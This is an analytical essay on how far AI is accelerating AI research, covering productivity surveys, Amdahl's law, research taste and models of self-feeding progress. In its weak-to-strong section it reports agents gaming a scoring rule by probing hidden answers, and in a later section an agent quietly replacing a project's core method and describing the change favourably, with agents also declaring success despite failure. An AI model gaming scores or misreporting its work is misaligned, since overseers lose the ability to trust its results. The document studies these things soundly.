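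Suppose a researcher has an eight-hour day and an important analysis that used to fill it but now takes four hours with AI. The researcher spends the other four hours building a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand but is only as useful as four hours of the old work. The day's work would once have taken 28 hours, so the researcher is 3.5 times as fast, but it is only as useful as 12 hours of the old work, so the gain in value is 1.5 times. This difference could explain a good part of the gap between Anthropic's figure of 4 and METR's lower figures, since people asked about their output tend to think about speed. Anthropic's staff also had a stronger model than the public did.

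METR's survey has its own problems. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and heavy users of AI may have been more likely to answer. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew what had happened in the 2025 trial.

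The developers in that trial took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The gap between belief and measurement was about 40 percentage points. AI has improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown no longer indicates how useful it is. The misjudgement matters more today than the slowdown does, because people still can't do the same week's work both with and without AI to compare.

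METR tried to repeat the trial but couldn't get a reliable result. Many developers now refuse to work without AI, which leaves no proper comparison group. Navigara reports that METR estimated a speed-up of roughly 18% for some of the original developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI would presumably have helped most on those tasks, so the 18% is probably too low.

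A trial could instead compare a newer model with an older one, which developers might accept more readily. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list an experiment on the benefit of extra capability among the data they would most like to see. METR suggests a cheaper approach, which is to ask managers rather than the people doing the work, since managers already have to decide whether AI is worth its cost.

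### A hundredfold rise in use

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a much larger number. In the six months to July 2026, the share of the company's research computing power used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold. The company's internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), grew about 22-fold.

A share can't exceed 100%, so it can rise a hundredfold only if it starts at 1% or less, as in a rise from 0.05% to 5%. The figure also measures what OpenAI puts in rather than what it gets out, and OpenAI accepts that such numbers alone don't measure research progress. Still, a company short of chips has to take them from other work to run agents, so the rise suggests that OpenAI's managers think agents are worth more than some of the experiments those chips could have run.

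OpenAI tests its models on tasks from its own research. GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, scored 68.3% on debugging research systems, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. It scored 61.1% on writing kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips, compared with 29.3% for GPT-5.5. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement.

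### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Kwa's analysis then estimates how much research output grows when researchers produce eight times as much code. Suppose that before AI arrived, they spent half their time on code and half on other work, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. In the simplest model economists use, Cobb-Douglas, research output equals the amount of code raised to the power 0.5, times the amount of other work raised to the power 0.5. If code grows by a factor of 8 and the other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

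This answer depends surprisingly little on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa finds a range of only 2.75 to 2.91 across plausible assumptions. The range is narrow because people produced 8 times as much code. They would have produced far more if code had become very easy to produce and was also very useful, and less if it had become only slightly easier to produce and wasn't much use.

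The equations happen to give a neat result for the number 8. With 45, the newer figure for code, they give anything from 3.7 to 12.2 times the research output. So even if the prospectus counts code in the same way, the larger number makes the estimate of the gain much less precise.

Kwa then relaxes the assumption that all code is alike. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the eightfold rise corresponds to 2.3 to 2.7 times the output. If AI's code is also 1.83 times as wordy, which is the midpoint of METR's trial, the estimate falls to 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, but says others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

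Research progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. Kwa uses a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed of progress rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. Under this rule, 2.8 times the output gives only about 1.8 times the progress, so the company's eightfold gain in code less than doubles its pace of research. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the output.

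Anthropic's own statements fit this fairly well. In April 2026 it judged that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two, mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. In its August risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it said its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but still less than twice as fast. METR's estimate for the autumn had a wide range, centred on about twice the earlier pace. By early November Anthropic considered itself close to its threshold for drastically accelerated progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The best single estimate from this evidence is that AI was making research about twice as fast in late 2026.

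### Amdahl's law

The figure falls from 8 to 2 because AI speeds up some of the work far more than the rest. Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect.

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, with 10 hours for setting direction and 90 for execution. If AI makes execution 10 times faster, that part takes 9 hours. People still need 10 hours to set direction, so the project takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster than before. Even if execution were instant, the project would still take 10 hours, so speeding up execution alone can't make it more than 10 times faster.

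In general, if people keep a fraction *h* of the original work and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, a project that took one unit of time now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*. The speed-up is the inverse of that:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

As *k* grows, the second term vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*.

If AI also takes over four fifths of the direction-setting, people keep 2 of the original 100 hours, and the ceiling on the speed-up rises from 10 to 50. The actual speed-up depends on how fast the AI is. At 10 times human speed, the other 98 hours of work take 9.8 hours, so the project takes 11.8 hours and the speed-up is about 8.5.

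| How much faster AI does its share | People keep 50% of the work | People keep 10% | People keep 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 33.6 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 9.9 | 47.7 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 | 50 |

When AI works at 10 times human speed, a company gains about 60% by handing over most of the direction-setting. At 1,000 times, it gains nearly fivefold. A company therefore gives up more by keeping people in charge as execution improves, and one that was happy to let people choose every experiment may find a few years later that it is giving up a great deal by doing so.

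The law's assumption that every project needs the same mix of work as before is too strict. In Kwa's example, where half of the original work isn't coding, a strict version of this assumption would have capped useful code at twice its old level, yet code at Anthropic grew eightfold. Some of that code may have been useless, but researchers can also try things instead of thinking them through. A team that once spent a week deciding which of twenty experiments to run can now run all twenty if it has the computing power.

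Under the milder Cobb-Douglas model, with direction-setting at 10% of the work, execution that is 10 times faster makes research 7.9 times faster instead of 5.3, and the speedup has no ceiling. The real speedup probably lies between the two models' estimates. Running all twenty experiments is a good substitute for choosing among them when each takes few resources and the results are clear, but it doesn't help decide whether the line of research was a good idea.

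### Could 100 people do the work of 10,000?

Favaro and Clark imagine a 100-person company doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000 people. Taken literally, that would require a 100-fold or 1,000-fold gain in productivity.

By Amdahl's law, AI can make research 100 times faster only if people do less than 1% of the original work themselves. For a task that once took a 40-hour week, a person would have less than 24 minutes to set the goal, follow progress and judge the result, because the AI's work also takes time. If the person used 12 minutes, the AI would have to do everything else about 200 times faster. To make research 1,000 times faster, the person would have to spend less than 2.4 minutes.

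Favaro and Clark describe direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If people keep 5% of the work, AI can make research at most 20 times faster. At 1%, the lowest whole percentage that fits the phrase, the limit is 100 times. The claim about 10,000 people is therefore at the very edge of their assumption, and the claim about 100,000 is well outside it unless AI also takes over most of the direction-setting. Their claim that a company of 100 can increasingly do the work of 1,000 is much easier to believe, because it requires only that people keep no more than a tenth of the work.

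There are two good replies to this. One is that large organisations are inefficient, so 10,000 people don't achieve 100 times as much as 100 people do. If ten times the staff produces only five times the output, 10,000 people produce 25 times as much as 100, and a small company could match them while its people still did up to 4% of the work. The other is that the milder economic model allows a hundredfold gain even if direction-setting is 10% of the work. Execution would need to become about 170 times faster, which is possible in principle.

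A company could also choose work that takes little direction. One engineer, for example, could oversee Claude's 800 fixes, which would otherwise have taken years of labour. A small company might well do as much of this work as a very large one. That would change a lot of office jobs, but it wouldn't make AI research go 100 times faster, because producing 100 times as many bug fixes and dashboards wouldn't give researchers 100 times as many good ideas.

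### The queue for code review

Human code review is one of these limits, and it has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. At most software companies, an engineer reads each proposed change before it goes into the shared code.

Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent 4 hours of a 40-hour week reviewing code. Reviewing 8 times as much code with the same care would take 32 hours a week, and reviewing 45 times as much would take 180, more than the 168 hours in a week. If the prospectus figure is anywhere near right, people must now be reading much less of each change, or AI must be reading it for them.

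As part of code review at Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The people who wrote and checked the code had missed those bugs, so this is a real improvement, though the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

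Kwa suggests that if AI writes code too quickly for researchers to read any of it, the code may become more bloated. The next reviewer would then have more to read. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but had roughly caught up by mid-2026. If it keeps improving, lighter review may do little harm, but a company can't safely assume this without somebody checking.

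The same pressure exists outside Anthropic. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their work, received about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's staff, working with AI, now come up with far more projects, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. If AI gives people ten times as many options, choosing among them may take longer, but the simple version of Amdahl's law treats the time people spend on a project as fixed. In the 100-hour project, if direction-setting grew from 10 hours to 15, the speed-up would fall from 5.3 to 4.2.

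A company can clear these queues by hiring more reviewers, accepting less careful review or letting AI decide, which is usually the cheapest option. Letting AI decide on a routine bug fix may not change who steers the research. But the company has the same incentive to let AI judge whether an experiment worked, and a long queue of results gives people a strong reason to stop judging them.

### Do the gains compound?

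Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude never develops good research taste, their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". They reason that people will spend most of their time setting direction and so steer far more work than before. That supports a large gain, but it doesn't show that the gain keeps growing.

If people keep 10% of the work, the first tenfold improvement in AI's execution of the rest makes research 5.3 times faster. A second takes the figure to 9.2, and a third takes it to 9.9, a further gain of only 8%. This would look like compounding over the first few generations of models, because each would bring a visible gain. The pace of research would then level off at almost ten times what it was without AI.

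To speed up again, the company would need to shrink the human share. If each new generation of AI took over four fifths of what people still did, the ceiling would rise from 10 to 50 to 250. Each increase would be a one-time gain that depended on people handing over more of their work, though from outside the series could look like smooth exponential growth.

People may not always have to give up decisions, because AI could also help them decide faster, for instance by summarizing a hundred experiments in a page of results with the doubtful ones marked. If this halved the time spent setting direction, the ceiling would rise from 10 to 20 while people still made every choice. How much control they kept would depend on whether they could check the page, since an AI that marks results as doubtful is already making some of the judgments.

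The human share seems to be shrinking. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from 0% in February, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026). We can't tell from that rise how quickly the rest will follow, because companies hand over the easiest work first. Much depends on whether AI can learn research taste.

Cunningham and colleagues find a similar problem in what researchers are trying to improve. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. If AI cuts that part to a tenth of the computing power, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold cut brings the total to 50.5, and it can never go below 50. Amdahl's law applies here too, with computing power in place of human hours.

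Some parts also have a natural limit. A kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI starts to help with whatever is holding it back. They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as when making a finished model run faster, and less where checking takes more, as when designing a new model.

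In the prospectus, Anthropic credits Claude's work on successive versions of itself with improving what it calls compute multipliers, advances that let the company train and run models with fewer resources. Reinvesting those savings in research could make the gains compound, but only if the speed-up from AI keeps growing from one round to the next.

As a rough check, Kwa's simplest model can be applied to the code figures. It puts researchers' output at about 1.6 times its old level at the end of 2025, 2.4 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.8 times in the second. Output therefore rose by about 50% and then by less than 20%, as it would if it were nearing a ceiling, although the second-quarter figure may cover only the first half of that quarter. The third-quarter code figure would put output at 6.7 times its old level, which would mean that growth was speeding up instead. So whether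 the gains were levelling off or speeding up in the autumn of 2026 depends largely on what Anthropic counted as a contribution.

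## Can AI systems choose what to research?

The work people still do in AI research is mostly setting its direction. If AI systems learn to do this well, companies will have a strong reason to let them. If they don't, people will stay in charge simply because the research goes better that way.

### Tasks, approaches and goals

If a model's error rate keeps jumping during training, an engineer can give an AI agent a specific task, such as restarting the run with smaller updates, or ask it to find the cause and let it choose how. Somebody also has to decide whether to tolerate the jumps or abandon the model design that causes them.

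The boundaries between goals and approaches are blurry because an approach contains smaller goals. If an agent decides to check the data before the hardware, it has chosen what to investigate for the next few hours. One way to measure the size of a choice is by how long it takes to find out that it was wrong.

| Level | Example | When a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Restart the run with smaller updates | Minutes or hours |
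| Approach | Find out why the error jumps | Hours or days |
| Goal | Decide whether to keep this model design | Months, or never |

A bad choice of goal may never show, because nobody carries out the project that the team turned down.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, and could find its own method when an engineer gave it a vague problem. Large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals. There is good evidence that AI systems can carry out research tasks, fairly good evidence that they can choose an approach, and little evidence that they can choose goals.

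### Second-guessing researchers

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. The company picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

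Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

These figures come from moments Anthropic chose because its researchers had gone wrong, so they don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

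Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how often Claude would have the better idea. Suppose a researcher takes a detour at one decision in ten and makes a strong move at the other nine. Claude would then have the better idea about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). For that to rise above half, the researcher would have to take detours at more than two thirds of decisions. Many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, so the true figure could be quite different. Claude might still be useful as a second opinion, but the researcher would need the judgement to know when to listen to it.

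The judge is another weakness. Anthropic ran the second set as a check on bias, and the low score there shows that the judge doesn't always prefer Claude's suggestions. But the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. Hindsight therefore favoured the model on the first set, where the researcher's choice had disappointed, and the researcher on the second. The judge and the models it assessed were also all versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots. Carrying out both suggestions and comparing the results would be fairer but more expensive.

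The improvement between models is easier to trust because they were all tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, chance could easily move either percentage by 8 points, so the 13-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

Favaro and Clark argue that everyday research is mostly a series of decisions about what to do next, which would make the test a fair measure of whether a model could run an investigation alone. That seems right for an investigation lasting hours or days. But a person had already chosen the problem in every session, and a model can take sensible steps in a project that wasn't worth starting.

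### Nine agents and one score

AI agents had more freedom in the April 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, where they far outdid two researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways for a strong model to learn from a weaker teacher. This problem stands in for the harder one of how people could supervise AI that is more capable than they are. On the main dataset, the strong model had to learn which of two chat replies people would prefer.

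The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%. The researchers recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of tuning four existing methods, which in this example would make the student right 64.6% of the time. The agents recovered 97% after five days, which would make it right 79.4% of the time. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

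The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. Two people working eight-hour days for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also used only methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. Even so, these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap in results.

The agents made many real choices, and they succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", checks how well the teacher's label for each example fits the way the strong model already groups similar examples, then trains on the half that fits best. It recovered 75% of the gap. In preliminary runs, agents did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of steps.

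People supplied the starting points, however. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The agents made much less progress this way, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

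Another preliminary run came closest to testing taste, because Claude had to write a large pool of specific research ideas before anyone tried them. The ideas were again similar to one another, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Claude did far better when it could try something, look at the result and change its mind, so much of its success seems to have come from quick feedback rather than from knowing in advance what was promising.

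The agents also found ways around the scoring rule. On a set of maths problems, one agent skipped the teacher and chose the most common answer, because it was usually right. On coding problems, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but they caught them and disqualified the entries. A human researcher who understood the project's purpose would have seen that the tricks were worthless because they taught nobody anything about supervision.

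The agents' legitimate methods had mixed success elsewhere. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% in maths but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect this was because their implementation was simple. They also found that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

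Anthropic chose this problem because it was unusually easy to automate, with a single objective measure of success. The agents did excellent research on it, but someone had already worked out how to measure success, which is much of the skill of choosing a research problem.

### Research without a reliable score

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to automate research from finding an idea to writing the paper. Their system produced new ideas by combining the findings of pairs of published papers. Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers who wrote those papers which ideas were good and feasible, then selected four and passed them to agents that planned and ran the experiments. Three of the four projects failed.

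In one of these, the agent was supposed to combine two methods for planning inside a learned simulation of the world. When training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, the agent replaced the planning method, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard one. It had in effect changed the research question to get around the problem, but it described the change as more efficient and in line with the latest research. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift".

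The fourth project showed why a promising method for detecting attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules doesn't work. The paper passed review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Three of the four reviewers, including the only human, gave it a borderline score.

Trehan and Chopra built an agent to decide what to do when an experiment failed, but they rarely used it, because people stopped most of the failed experiments themselves. They also report that their agents showed weak scientific taste when designing experiments and tended to declare success despite obvious failure. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer models probably no longer have some of the other problems, such as installing outdated software or forgetting earlier settings. The study also covered only four projects, which is too few to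 estimate a failure rate.

A stronger model had some of the same trouble. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed (METR, 2026). On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. One open-ended task is weak evidence, but the model's poor choices on it contrast sharply with its results on well-defined work.

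METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and, as Lorica points out, may not apply to more complex work.

### Who makes the decisions now

A company could let AI choose its research before AI is good at choosing, or keep people in charge long after it is. So it helps to look at who makes the decisions.

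Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered details such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

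People who understood the subject got more out of Claude, and this understanding mattered more than knowing how to code. An expert's typical instruction led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice's. About 15% of novices' sessions ended in success that the researchers could verify, such as code passing its tests, compared with around 30% for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

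The study is limited as evidence about AI research. Most of the sessions had nothing to do with building AI, and it leaves out the large amount of work agents do without a person typing instructions, where people probably make the fewest decisions. It also measures who made the decisions, not who would have made them better. Somebody who wants a website, for example, will naturally choose what goes on it, however good Claude's taste becomes.

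People can delegate an important task to an AI system and still choose the goal. Another study found that more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), but this doesn't necessarily mean that Claude chose the goals. A manager who asks an agent to move a company's payroll to a new system takes a serious risk but still decides what the agent should do.

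#### What "led" means

The most direct figure for AI research is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, presents the estimate as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own next version. According to IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. One Claude instance investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and another rated the result on Epoch AI's scale.

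Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. The ratings may be somewhat generous, but if Anthropic measured both months in the same way, the rise in the share Claude led, from less than 1% in February, is hard to dismiss.

But leading a task is different from choosing it. In the training run example, Claude would be leading if the engineer asked why the error kept jumping and supervised while Claude worked out the rest. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally weighted research tasks, 40 of which are decisions about what to pursue. Claude could lead the other 960 and score 96% while people still made all 40 decisions.

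Anthropic's hiring suggests that the people who work most closely with Claude still expect to need human judgement. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than technical expertise and implementation skills. Junior positions also make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before.

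Researchers usually develop research taste by spending years on other people's projects and seeing which ones work out. If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people may eventually be able to direct AI systems or notice the systems' mistakes.

### Can training supply taste?

Favaro and Clark suggest that research taste might be just another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. They point out that models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny, solve linguistic riddles or reason about what other people believe. The improvement on the next-step test fits this pattern.

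Learning to explain jokes is much easier for a model than learning to choose research directions, because the internet is full of jokes and almost anybody can tell within seconds whether an explanation makes sense. Reinforcement learning works best when a model can make many attempts and get a reliable score for each. A coding exercise can provide thousands of scores in an afternoon. A company that backs 50 research directions a year and takes a year to judge them gets only 50. Each score also depends on luck, the team's skill and how much computing power the project received, and the directions the company rejected get no score at all.

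Scientists mostly write about what worked, so a model trained on published research gets little of the experience that teaches a person what to avoid. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Sawhney and Sellke found that models often overestimated the power of existing methods. This didn't surprise them, because mathematical papers seldom explain why a more obvious strategy fails.

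AI could help supply the missing experience. Automated researchers record every failed idea and bad setting, and Wen and colleagues propose training later ones on these logs. A company could also train a model to predict which of two small experiments will give the better result, and check its predictions the same day. Models seem quite capable of learning this kind of short-term research judgment.

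Small experiments can mislead researchers about what will work at larger scale. In the weak-to-strong project, ideas that relied on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models the agents used, but Wen and colleagues think these ideas might work on more capable models. An AI system that learned its research taste from those experiments could learn to reject ideas that would work at full scale.

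Weak-to-strong supervision might help AI systems learn to choose what to research. Anthropic hopes that better methods would let people train AI on tasks that are hard to score, such as planning research projects. Human judgement would be the weak teacher, and the AI would learn to outperform it. If the agents' methods had worked in production, they would have been a step towards fixing the agents' own lack of research taste.

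#### Trying everything

Wen and colleagues question whether taste is necessary. If taste just means picking research directions that turn out well, trying many varied directions might find them equally well. Refined taste might even lead a researcher to miss the best idea, since a crude idea can work better than an elegant one.

Whether AI systems can choose what to research depends on how much each attempt costs. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's. If a trial costs $100, the agent spends an average of $5,000 per success and the researcher spends $500, and most companies would pay the difference. If a trial is a $1 million training run, the agent spends $50 million and the researcher $5 million. Trials in the weak-to-strong project were cheap because each training run took less than two hours.

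Bad ideas can also look good by accident. Suppose a test passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas from the researcher, 200 are good and 40 bad ones also pass. Out of 1,000 from the agent, 20 are good and 49 bad ones also pass, so most of its apparent discoveries are wrong. A company that wants to make up for poor taste with volume therefore needs much stricter tests. Anthropic similarly says that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. Designing the tests would then become an important way for people to direct the research.

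#### Perspiration

Favaro and Clark also argue that most progress in AI doesn't need much taste. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already very good at this work. They cite Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and say machines are taking over the perspiration.

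AI with mediocre taste can probably speed up research a great deal, but incremental work involves difficult choices too. A team may have dozens of changes that each help a small model slightly, but only enough computing power to try a few of them in a large training run. Breakthroughs are rare but have disproportionate influence, because a new design can determine which problems other researchers spend the next five years fixing.

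It is hard to say how soon AI will be able to make these choices. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for forecasting how the automation of AI research will develop. AI will most likely keep getting better at choices it can check within hours or days, while lagging on choices that take months to prove right or wrong. Logs of past research and better ways of training on vague goals could narrow this gap, and nothing in the evidence suggests that it is permanent.

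Research taste helps predict which projects will succeed, but even perfect taste wouldn't settle what a company ought to research. Whether to build a cheaper model or a safer one also depends on what people want, and no number of experiments will reveal the right answer. A system that made this choice would have to apply priorities that people had given it, or aims of its own, if it had any. People could leave every prediction to AI and still make that choice themselves, as long as they had some way to tell when the predictions were wrong.

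## When would improvement feed on itself?

If AI systems do acquire research taste and a company lets them do all of its research, progress would probably jump, because the systems work quickly and the company can run many copies of them. Whether the pace would keep rising after that depends on how the gains in research ability compare with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Economists have long made this comparison for other industries, and several recent models of AI progress start from an equation Charles Jones published in 1995.

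### Jones's equation

The equation describes how a stock of ideas grows. Researchers who apply it to AI usually take the stock to be algorithmic efficiency, or *A*. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 made it 700 times faster to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

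increase in *A* per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *L* is research labour and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

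Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *L*^λ / *A*^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, growth is half as fast once efficiency has quadrupled. A company can maintain the original growth rate only by hiring, and if λ is 0.6, it needs about 1.8 times as many researchers each time *A* doubles. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have likewise found that steady progress takes more and more research effort.

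### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that the company's stock of chips is fixed. If better algorithms let the company run proportionally more AI researchers on those chips, doubling *A* also doubles *L*. Putting *A* in place of *L* changes the equation:

increase in *A* per year = constant × *A*^(1+λ−β)

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how the new exponent determines the growth of *A*. If the exponent is exactly 1, *A* grows exponentially. Below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, and above 1 it rises. So progress speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

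Small differences matter a great deal. Take λ as 0.6 and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on *A* | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 0.93 times | 1.15 times |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 4 years |

AI does all the research in both columns. In the first, new ideas get harder to find slowly, and efficiency is doubling every six months by the time it has risen a thousandfold. In the second, they get harder to find a bit faster, and the next doubling from that point takes four years. Twice as many chips would make progress about 1.5 times as fast in either column, but wouldn't change whether successive doublings get shorter, as in the first, or longer, as in the second.

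Papers on this subject define *r* differently. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the first column and 0.8 in the second. Eth and Davidson use it for how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. In Jones's model that is λ/β, or 1.2 in the first column and 0.75 in the second. Both definitions put the threshold for accelerating progress at 1, but other values of *r* can't be compared directly between the two.

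Ord adds that the equation describes an efficiency explosion, because the AI researchers become cheaper to run but not more intelligent. In reality, they could also work on making themselves more intelligent, so the equation may understate what is possible.

### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody has good separate estimates of λ and β for AI, but their ratio can be estimated from past growth rates. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, extra labour must have offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas almost exactly, and λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI calls this the conventional way to infer whether the feedback loop would explode. It would if the ratio is above 1, meaning that efficiency has grown faster than research effort. Suppose efficiency has tripled every year. If research effort has also tripled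 every year, the ratio is 1 and AI research is on the borderline. If effort has only doubled every year, the ratio is about 1.6.

Eth and Davidson concluded in 2025 that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. That year, Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for the ratio, the same as in the first column above, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60% likely that full automation of AI research would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would produce more than ten.

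Those percentages include cases in which the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. Some of the speed-up would come from the initial jump in research labour, which could produce three years of progress in one even if the pace then fell. Forethought, the research organisation that published both papers, puts the odds of a self-sustaining acceleration at about 50% for the software loop alone, about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and 80% for one in which AI expands chip production.

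The estimates vary so widely that, on the software evidence, the odds of improvement feeding on itself are roughly even. The historical method also assumes that a million AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns as the people before them, although nobody has run a research programme of that kind.

Even if we knew the ratio precisely, we wouldn't know how quickly progress would accelerate. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25, the ratio would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.97 times as long as the last instead of 0.93. The initial jump would also be smaller, because ten times as many researchers make progress four times as fast if λ is 0.6, but only twice as fast if it is 0.3. A low λ means that research is hard to do in parallel, which is why Epoch AI thinks limits on parallel work could delay an explosion.

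### A threshold for present-day AI
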